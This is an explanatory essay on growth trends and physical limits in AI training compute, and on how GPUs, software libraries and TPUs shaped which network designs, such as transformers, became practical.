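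To bring in money, replace the number of chips and the speed of each with spending and speed per dollar. In its data on the leading AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year while hardware cost doubled, so speed per dollar must have grown about 25% a year. Training runs have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, which gives

2.0 (spending) × 1.25 (speed per dollar) × 1.4 (duration) = 3.5-fold growth a year

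The most recent estimates are higher:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5-fold | 2026 estimate |
| Speed per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold | since 2023 |
| New AI compute sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |

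Every row except the last comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4-fold to 6-fold. Multiplying growth in cost by growth in speed per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured rate. Duration needs no separate factor here because a longer run uses more chip time and so costs more.

Training duration cannot keep growing for long, because a developer who trains for more than about nine months ends up with a model based on old chips and old methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

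But the supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in frontier training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures supply in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, three times as many as a year earlier, though not all of them were running yet. Sales of new compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

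A single training run uses only a small part of the total. At 40% utilisation, 20 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in three months, 250 times the estimate for Grok 4. A developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, so its overall share of the world's chips is a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining 4-fold annual growth would then require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1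 trillion.

That calculation depends on a small gap between two uncertain growth rates, so the dates could easily be off by years. But the gap does exist for now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists compute spending as growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, both faster than chip supply.

### Extending the trend

OpenAI's 2018 analysis is the best-known example of trend extrapolation. OpenAI researchers estimated the compute used for well-known results and found that it grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Compute doubled every 3.4 months over that period, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Between 1959 and 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

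OpenAI argued that the trend could last "several more years", since the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. It gave no figure for any later year, and it warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked how long it could last.

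Growth in training compute fell below the tenfold-a-year trend almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on OpenAI's ratio. GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the 6N rule gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, but the trend predicted about 400 times as much. Extending the trend to mid-2025 gives about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, ten thousand times the estimate for Grok 4.

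OpenAI's analysis suggests why. In 2012 researchers typically trained on one to eight GPUs, and by 2016 some used a hundred. The field could move from desk-side computers to data centres only once, and after that someone had to pay for each further increase. If speed per dollar grew 40% a year, tenfold annual growth in compute required spending to rise sevenfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a $5 million machine would have passed the world's entire hardware budget in a little over six years. AlphaGo Zero was also an unusually large project for its time, so a trend line ending there was bound to look steep.

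### Working from cost

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* started from what developers could afford. Cotra wanted to estimate when transformative AI (TAI), AI that would change the world economy, might arrive. As Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, she treated compute as a key bottleneck. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then asked in which year someone would be able to pay for it:

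affordable compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest run

In her central case, the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion in 2020 dollars, and a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, while the price of compute halves every two and a half years.

This gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The price assumption was reasonable too. An H100 bought for $26,000 and run for three years at 40% of its 8-bit peak performs about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. If servers, buildings and electricity triple the cost, that falls to about 1 × 10^18, or 5 × 10^17 with 16-bit numbers.

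Cotra's growth rate after 2025 looks much too low, though. Her two doubling times combine to about 1.9-fold growth a year, giving 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 2030. The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation it could perform that many FLOP in three months, four years ahead of her schedule. She expected spending to grow rapidly in the early 2020s and then slowly and steadily, but the rapid growth has continued. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a comparison with Epoch's data that similarly found Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms.

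### Looking for bottlenecks

In 2024, Epoch AI asked what could stop training compute from growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the supply of each necessary input, the share one developer could get, and the largest training run that share would allow.

| Possible limit | Supply for the largest run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
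| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in moving data | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and 4-fold growth each year for six years leads to the same figure. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips. It did not forecast whether developers would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

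| Forecast | Growth per year | Largest run in 2025 (FLOP) | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended | 10-fold | 5 × 10^30 | |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.9-fold after 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 4-fold | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Estimated record | 5-fold since 2020 | 5 × 10^26 | |

After two years, Epoch's forecast is holding up. Grok 4 was ahead of the 4-fold trend. Epoch estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, which would require a world supply of around 100 million if one developer could get a fifth of it. At the current growth rate, total sales will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a single site would have 20 million H100-equivalents in early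 2029. Announced plans are a little below this trend. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, when the trend would put the largest site at about 6 million.

This forecast has faced an easier test than the other two, since only a third of its period has passed. Epoch also produced most of the data for the comparison. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the largest runs of 2026 used.

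### Transistors, power and chip factories

Some of the limits that forecasters propose are much firmer than others. The best-known is a limit on how small transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, can get. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, and eventually that energy becomes comparable to the random energy of heat, so the transistor starts to switch by itself. Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that this happens when the gate, the part that controls the current, is 4 to 5 nanometres long. She expected the industry to reach that length by about 2030. Another limit comes from printing circuits with light, which cannot resolve details much smaller than half its wavelength. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they scatter electrons, which blurs the pattern.

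Neither obstacle is absolute. The minimum gate length depends on the material, and manufacturers can stack transistors instead of shrinking them. Total compute also depends only partly on better transistors. In Dally's breakdown, better manufacturing processes account for only a small part of the gain in GPU speed. A developer can also buy more chips of the same kind. Slower progress on transistors would mostly make compute more expensive and use more power.

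Epoch's estimate of the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP depends heavily on gains in energy efficiency. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, on 16,000 H100s. Each needed 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, for a total of 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. Without the fourfold gain in chip efficiency, the same run would need more than 20 GW, which is within Epoch's range for several sites combined but far beyond any single site.

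Time limits the supply of power more than money does. Epoch estimated that a gas power station costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon emissions, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. A developer could therefore pay for its own power stations without adding much to its total budget. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but transmission lines take about ten, and new plants in the US have recently waited five years for a grid connection. Developers who want more power in 2030 have to order much of it well in advance, but it is hard to identify an upper limit on how much they could get.

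Chip production is harder to expand because a few companies control the critical steps. In 2024 Epoch calculated that a year's output of H100s used only about 5% of the capacity that TSMC, NVIDIA's main manufacturer, had for that generation of chips. The shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that both still limited production in 2025, and memory became scarcer in 2026. Epoch estimated that if TSMC devoted all its most advanced factories to AI chips, the largest training run in 2030 could reach 10^30 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. This is a ceiling for the decade because new factories take years to build, but it is 5 to 100 times higher than the forecast.

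Money could still run out before any of these. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the largest developers now plan to spend far more than they earn.

Training data is the least certain limit. The largest known dataset in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web holds about 500 trillion. Under the usual compute-optimal rule, developers increase data and parameters in the same proportion, so 30 times the data allows 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Training beyond that would require images, video or model-generated text. Epoch's range for the compute that data will allow spans more than three orders of magnitude because nobody knows how well these sources substitute for human writing.

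Constantin's worst-case forecast for training compute has already proved too low. She noted that memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. In her worst case, the time spent on memory traffic could at most double, so training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030. Epoch's estimates imply that it grew 25-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and Grok 4 in 2025. She treated memory as a shared bottleneck in that case, but each additional accelerator has its own memory, and larger batches require less memory traffic per operation. Constantin acknowledged that better algorithms might loosen the constraint.

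### Moving data between chips

Adding chips helps only if they can share the work efficiently. Developers split a training run in several ways at once. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different parts of each batch, then combine their corrections to the parameters. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of a weight matrix and exchange partial results within every layer. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass results from one chip to the next.

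Spreading the same model and batch over more chips leaves each chip with smaller matrices to multiply. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices of about 900 by 900 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Once the matrices are smaller than that, adding chips leaves a growing share of each chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

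Larger batches would help, but only up to what researchers call the critical batch size. The training software uses each batch to estimate how to adjust the parameters, and once that estimate is precise enough, more examples add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the critical batch size grows with roughly the sixth root of training compute, so a million times as much compute would allow a batch only ten times as large. They also cite measurements by Bi and colleagues that suggest something closer to the cube root, which would allow a batch a hundred times as large. Much of the disagreement about the limit is over this exponent.

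With the slower growth and a three-month run, they find that utilisation starts to fall at about 10^28 FLOP on ordinary data-centre networks. The fastest networks available in 2024 would raise this threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. Beyond the threshold, adding chips still increases the total speed, but each one contributes less.

Delays set a harder limit. A model has to finish one layer before it starts the next, and one batch before it starts the next. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer takes four consecutive matrix multiplications per batch, two forward and two back. Each has an unavoidable delay of about 9 microseconds for starting the operation and exchanging results:

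minimum training time = 4 × layers × delay × (training tokens / batch size)

With 100 layers, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion batches. At 4 million tokens each, that is about 9 × 10^15 tokens. The compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with 440 trillion parameters, and the 6N rule gives a total of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Buying more chips does not change this figure. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at about 10^31, and Epoch's range of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 comes from a similar calculation with larger batches, longer runs and slower connections.

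Under this formula, doubling the batch size, halving the number of layers or halving the delay would each allow twice as many parameters and twice as many tokens, and therefore four times the compute. A tenfold reduction in delay would raise the limit a hundredfold, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that delays can fall further than that with anything like present technology. To raise the limit more, developers would need larger batches or wider, shallower models, and nobody knows how far they can take either change without making training less efficient.

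The limit from delays is thus fairly certain, but even the forecast for 2030 is 50 times smaller. The 10^28 threshold is much closer, and Colossus 2 could almost reach it in three months. The threshold is also much less certain, because it depends on the fourth power of one of the estimated quantities, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph claim accuracy only to within an order of magnitude or two. Past runs can't be used to test it, since all those with public estimates were at least 20 times smaller.

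The distance between sites limits the size of a training run surprisingly little. Epoch considered data centres spread around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where synchronising the copies of a model would take 110 milliseconds. With batches of 60 million tokens, a 300-day run could still reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The amount of data sent between sites is a bigger problem. With one large 2024 network switch, each exchange for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about 5 seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But developers can install more switches and fibre at a modest cost compared with the chips.

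### Whether training still needs giant machines

Many forecasters use the size of the largest chip cluster to estimate the size of the largest training run. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that this connection is weakening. Glenn Lockwood helped run a very large training cluster at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a data-storage company.

Lockwood contrasts two OpenAI models. Microsoft built an enormous machine to train one of them, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI released in February 2025. Lockwood does not name the model, but the dates fit GPT-4.5. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. The other, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. It was far more successful, and Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older machine. He thinks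 developers learned that better training methods helped more than size. He attributes the giant sites that opened later mostly to sunk costs, since companies began planning them in 2023.

Lockwood also examined about two dozen production training runs and found that developers were training moderately sized models for hours or days instead of huge ones for months. A job that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000. The cost is the same, but engineers do not have to watch the machines around the clock for weeks, and they find out sooner if a run has failed.

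Lockwood says that parts of this are guesswork. His evidence about the reasoning model is that Microsoft announced no second giant machine and that OpenAI never described the training as difficult. He does not say whose training runs he examined, so they may not include those of the leading developers. Sunk costs also do not explain why the record for the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, or why Meta plans a site more than twice as large as Colossus 2. But companies have other uses for such sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users, and that in 2024 most of the research compute went to experiments, not to final training runs.

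If Lockwood is even partly right, forecasts based on cluster size can be wrong about training time. Colossus 2, at 40% utilisation, could repeat the Grok 4 run in under five days. Sites could therefore grow for years while the largest runs used the same amount of compute and finished sooner. Forecasts based on cluster size can also be too low, because a developer that trains across several sites can exceed the capacity of its largest one. Forecasting from a developer's total compute avoids both problems, but it requires estimating the fraction that goes to a single run, which companies do not disclose. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A three-month run on a tenth of them would use about 1 × 10^27 FLOP, and one on half of them more than 5 × 10^27.

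## How GPUs and their libraries decided which networks were practical

The compute a developer can buy limits a network's size, but some kinds of network use that compute much more efficiently than others. Between 2009 and 2017, GPUs, the software libraries written for them and Google's first TPU made networks built on large matrix multiplications far cheaper to run. Researchers came to design new networks to suit this hardware and software, and the transformer is the most successful example.

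### From graphics cards to AlexNet

By 1989 researchers had most of the methods behind modern deep networks, including convolutional layers and backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter. But their computers were too slow to train large networks. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, used a GPU to train a 100-million-parameter deep belief network, an early kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled data. Training took about a day instead of several weeks. They noted that slow training had until then forced researchers to use smaller models.

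GPUs had only recently become convenient for such work. Until 2007, programmers had to express a calculation as a series of drawing operations. That year NVIDIA released CUDA, which let them program its GPUs in a language similar to C.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used CUDA to find out whether a plain network would do well if it was big enough. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits on which researchers had turned to increasingly complicated methods. They trained networks with two to nine hidden layers and up to 12 million weights, and kept distorting the digits so that a network rarely trained on the same image twice. A single GTX 280 graphics card ran the training 40 times as fast as a CPU.

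The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the previous record holder. A four-digit margin is too small to prove much, but a plain old method at least matched the specialised ones. Training took almost five days and would have taken about six months at CPU speed, which helps explain why nobody had tried it. The experiment isolates the effect of hardware unusually well, because the dataset, the distortions and the training algorithm were all at least seven years old.

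Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) applied the same approach to photographs in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and sorted images into 1,000 categories. Each of their GTX 580 GPUs had only 3 GB of memory, too little to train the network on one. The parameters took up only 0.24 GB at four bytes each, but training also requires storing each layer's output for every image in the batch, along with the corrections to the parameters. Because of this memory limit, they put half of each layer's neurons on each of two GPUs and connected neurons across the GPUs only at certain layers.

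"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) said that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and acceptable training time, and predicted that faster GPUs would improve the results without any new ideas. Deep networks later cut the error rate in the annual ImageNet contest from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% a few years later.

Large datasets were also necessary, since AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled images. But hardware greatly affected who could do such work. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) reports that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats. By her count, a system published a year later in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

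### A shared library for convolutions

To use a GPU well, a programmer has to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. By 2014, several software frameworks for describing and training networks had their own convolution kernels, which their developers had to retune for each new generation of GPU. NVIDIA's cuDNN library replaced much of this duplicated work.

Written out directly, applying a convolutional layer's filters, or small grids of weights, across a batch of images takes seven nested loops, and code that is fast for one combination of image size, filter size and batch size is often slow for another. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *cuDNN*, instead treated it as a matrix multiplication. Each row of the first matrix holds the weights of one filter, and each column of the second holds the patch of image under the filter at one position:

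(filters × weights per filter) × (weights per filter × positions) = filters × positions

Neighbouring patches overlap, so the second matrix contains most pixels many times. One tested layer has 128 filters of 9 by 9 pixels across 96 channels, and processes 128 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each filter has 7,776 weights and is applied at about 401,000 positions across the images. The second matrix would take up 12.5 GB, about 62 times as much as the images themselves and four times the memory of one of AlexNet's GPUs. The cuDNN library avoids storing the whole matrix by assembling small blocks of it in on-chip memory just before multiplying them.

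cuDNN brought a modest gain in speed. Caffe, a popular framework, trained a standard network 1.36 times as fast with it. cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, a specialised library by Krizhevsky, and did best on small batches. cuDNN mattered more because it made this speed available to everyone. Caffe's users had to set only one option when installing the framework, and cuDNN ran well on a newer generation of GPU without retuning. A researcher could train a standard convolutional network without writing any parallel code.

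That convenience extended only to operations in the library. Chetlur and colleagues still listed three-dimensional convolutions, and layers that use different weights at each position, as possible additions. Anyone who wanted a fast version of an operation the library lacked had to write the kernel. But Caffe's cuDNN layers did speed up "group convolution", in which each filter is applied to only some of the channels. AlexNet had used this pattern to fit on two GPUs, so a workaround for GPUs with 3 GB of memory had become a standard operation.

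### Google's first TPU

Google had considered special hardware for its data centres since 2006, but its spare CPUs could handle the few suitable applications almost for free. In 2013, however, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks for speech recognition. Its engineers designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months. The chip was for inference only, and Google bought GPUs for training.

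Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server CPU and an NVIDIA K80 GPU on the six networks whose rooflines appear above. There were two of each type:

| Type of network | Share of TPU work, July 2016 | GPU speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (CPU = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 61% | 2.5 and 0.3 | 41.0 and 18.5 |
| LSTMs | 29% | 0.4 and 1.2 | 3.5 and 1.2 |
| CNNs | 5% | 1.6 and 2.7 | 40.3 and 71.0 |

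On average, weighting each network by its use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. The GPU did badly partly because users were waiting for results. One of the MLPs had to return them within 7 milliseconds, which forced the GPU to use small batches and run at 37% of its maximum rate. The TPU reached 80% of its maximum under the same limit.

The LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, gained very little although they made up 29% of the work. They ran in smaller batches than the MLPs, so memory bandwidth limited them even more. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that with the K80's type of memory, the TPU would have been about three times as fast on average, with nearly all the gain going to MLPs and LSTMs. They said they might have designed such a chip if they had had more than 15 months, so the tight schedule had widened the gap between convolutional and recurrent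 networks.

Chip researchers were already concentrating on convolutional networks. Jouppi and colleagues counted nine papers on neural network accelerators at a leading computer architecture conference in 2016, and all nine dealt with convolutional networks.

### Why transformers displaced recurrent networks

Until 2017, recurrent networks were the standard choice for language. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a state, a vector that summarises everything so far. At each position it computes a new state from the previous state and the current token:

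state at position t = f(state at position t − 1, token t)

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why recurrent networks are hard to run in parallel. A chip can prepare the vectors for all the tokens at once, but it cannot compute the third state until it has computed the second. Backpropagation must also go through the states one at a time, in reverse order. A text twice as long takes twice as many consecutive steps, however many arithmetic units the chip has.

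Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and introduced the transformer, in which only attention carries information between positions. During training the whole text is already known, so the network can predict every next token at the same time. A mask hides the later tokens from each position so that the network cannot simply copy the answer. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the positions, attention is

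attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. Apart from the softmax, this is two matrix multiplications. The rest of the layer consists mostly of ordinary weight matrices, which the chip applies to all positions at once.

Vaswani and colleagues compared how the cost of different layers grows with the number of positions n, the vector length d and, for convolutions, the filter width k:

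| Layer | Operations | Consecutive steps | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | 1 | log n, to base k |
| Self-attention | n² × d | 1 | 1 |

Attention needs fewer operations than recurrence only if the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. With vectors of 512 numbers, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 50 tokens, but four times as many for a text of 2,048 tokens. These counts leave out the transformer's weight matrices, which add operations that grow as n × d², as recurrence's do, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each vector. For long texts, the transformer is faster because it needs fewer consecutive steps, though it can require more arithmetic.

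The number of steps also affects how well a chip uses its arithmetic units. Vaswani and colleagues trained on eight P100 GPUs with about 25,000 tokens of source text per batch, or roughly 3,100 per GPU. A recurrent network with the same batch could multiply its weights by only one token from each text at a time:

| Batch on one GPU | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 125 sentences of 25 tokens | 25 steps of 125 rows | 1 step of 3,125 rows |
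| About 3 texts of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 steps of 3 rows | 1 step of about 3,100 rows |

By the roofline estimate, a P100 needs about 29 rows to reach its peak speed at 16 bits, and an H100 needs about 300. The recurrent network could keep a P100 busy on short sentences, but on the long texts it would reach at most about 10% of the peak, and on an H100 at most about 1%. The actual share can be higher, because the weights of a small layer can stay in on-chip memory between steps and a developer with enough memory can process more texts together. Still, tensor cores lowered the share of peak speed that the network could reach after 2017, just as developers were moving to longer texts.

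Hardware also influenced how the transformer computes attention. An earlier method, called additive attention, compared queries and keys with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products, which take a similar number of operations in theory, because fast matrix multiplication code made them much quicker in practice. They divided the dot products by √d because undivided ones had worked less well than additive attention for long vectors. They also suspected that a more sophisticated comparison might give better results.

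On English-to-German translation, the transformer beat all earlier systems. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones:

| System | Type | BLEU | Training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| GNMT, several models combined | Recurrent | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, base | Attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
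| Transformer, big | Attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base transformer trained in 12 hours and, by Vaswani and colleagues' estimate, took about a seventh as much computation as a single GNMT model, Google's own translation system. They estimated computation by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an estimate of each GPU's speed, so time that a GPU spent waiting counts as computation. The table therefore shows that the transformer was a better use of a GPU, but not whether it was a better network.

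### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls this problem the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She gives several examples from the history of computing.

Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not make its components precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main principles about a century later. This shows that a good idea can fail for lack of hardware, but it is a weak example of a hardware lottery because no rival design won in its place.

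Hooker's example of neural networks is stronger. Researchers reinvented backpropagation several times between the 1960s and the 1980s, and some argued in the early 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. Companies and laboratories built parallel computers, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but designed most of them for logic programs. Later chips for neural networks sold too poorly to cover their development costs. GPUs succeeded because people who played video games had already paid for their development. Cireşan and colleagues' results support Hooker's argument, since an old algorithm became competitive once the hardware was fast enough.

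Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. Hooker argues that this helped symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, stay popular. But researchers may also have chosen these languages because they already believed in symbolic AI.

In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two engineers at Google DeepMind, describe the objection that deep learning won "fair and square", because methods that improve with more compute will eventually beat those that do not. They are not convinced. Chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms become dominant, and companies then build chips that favour them even more. Researchers can show that a method improves with compute only if some affordable machine runs it at scale,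 so the objection does not account for methods that were never tested that way.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The transformer is a better test case than most because its main rival ran on the same chips, though slowly.

### Merit and fit in the transformer's success

Some writers attribute the transformer's dominance mainly to GPUs. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), for example, calls the transformer the path of least resistance on chips designed for matrix multiplication. If GPUs were the whole explanation, recurrent networks should perform about as well as transformers when speed does not matter.

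*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same data with texts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a text as well as the transformers did, but were worse at later ones. This fits Vaswani and colleagues' comparison of path lengths. An LSTM has to carry information about an early word through hundreds of updates to a state of fixed size, whereas attention can look it up directly, and a faster chip would not remove that difference.

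*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares LSTMs with modern transformers by training FLOP, so its results don't reflect how efficiently each uses a GPU. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating the trend to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

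That last figure is uncertain because the largest model in the experiment had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. If GPUs attract researchers to one architecture, that architecture also gets most of the tuning, and will then look better even in a comparison that ignores speed.

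Results from newer recurrent networks suggest that the weakness came more from the LSTM than from recurrence in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that one of these networks, the xLSTM, outperforms transformers trained with the same amount of compute.

A network design's merit is hard to separate from its fit with GPUs in the historical record, because both favour transformers most on long texts, where LSTMs forget earlier words and leave GPU capacity idle. Their effects on training time also multiply, because training time is the total computation a network needs divided by the rate at which the GPUs perform it.

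The FLOP a network needs to reach a given accuracy measure how good the network is, and the share of the chip's peak speed it reaches measures how well it suits the chip. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train both architectures at much larger sizes, tune them with equal effort, and record both quantities. If the recurrent network needed no more FLOP but took longer, hardware would explain why it lost. If it needed several times as many, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, it would have lost even on a chip that ran both equally well. Repeating the runs on a chip that handles consecutive steps efficiently would check whether the measured share of peak reflects the hardware rather than poor kernels.

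During decoding, a transformer loses its parallelism and rereads a growing KV cache, while a recurrent network rereads only its fixed-size state. Hardware therefore favours recurrent networks at this stage, yet developers chose transformers anyway. The most plausible explanation is that the transformer was better than the LSTM as well as better suited to GPUs, and that its training speed let researchers discover this quickly. It is still unknown whether it was better than the recurrent networks that researchers might have developed with the same effort.

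## The cost of designs that standard chips and libraries do not support

LSTMs ran slowly on GPUs, but the standard libraries supported their operations. Several groups have measured the penalty for using operations that the libraries lack, and compilers and AI systems that write kernels have started to reduce it.

### Capsule networks

In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published the capsule network, a new kind of image-recognition network. A capsule is a small group of neurons that detects one part of an object, such as a nose, and outputs its pose, meaning its position and orientation. The capsule multiplies this pose by a small matrix of weights to predict the pose of a larger object, such as a face. A routing procedure compares these predictions, or votes, from many capsules over several rounds and gives more weight to those that agree.

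In a common version of the capsule network, each capsule's pose is a 4-by-4 matrix, so a layer performs a huge number of tiny matrix multiplications instead of one large one. These multiplications produce votes, and each number in a vote takes about 8 FLOP to compute and two bytes to store at 16 bits. If the chip writes the votes to memory, the layer performs at most 4 FLOP per byte of memory traffic, while an H100 needs about 300 to reach its peak speed.

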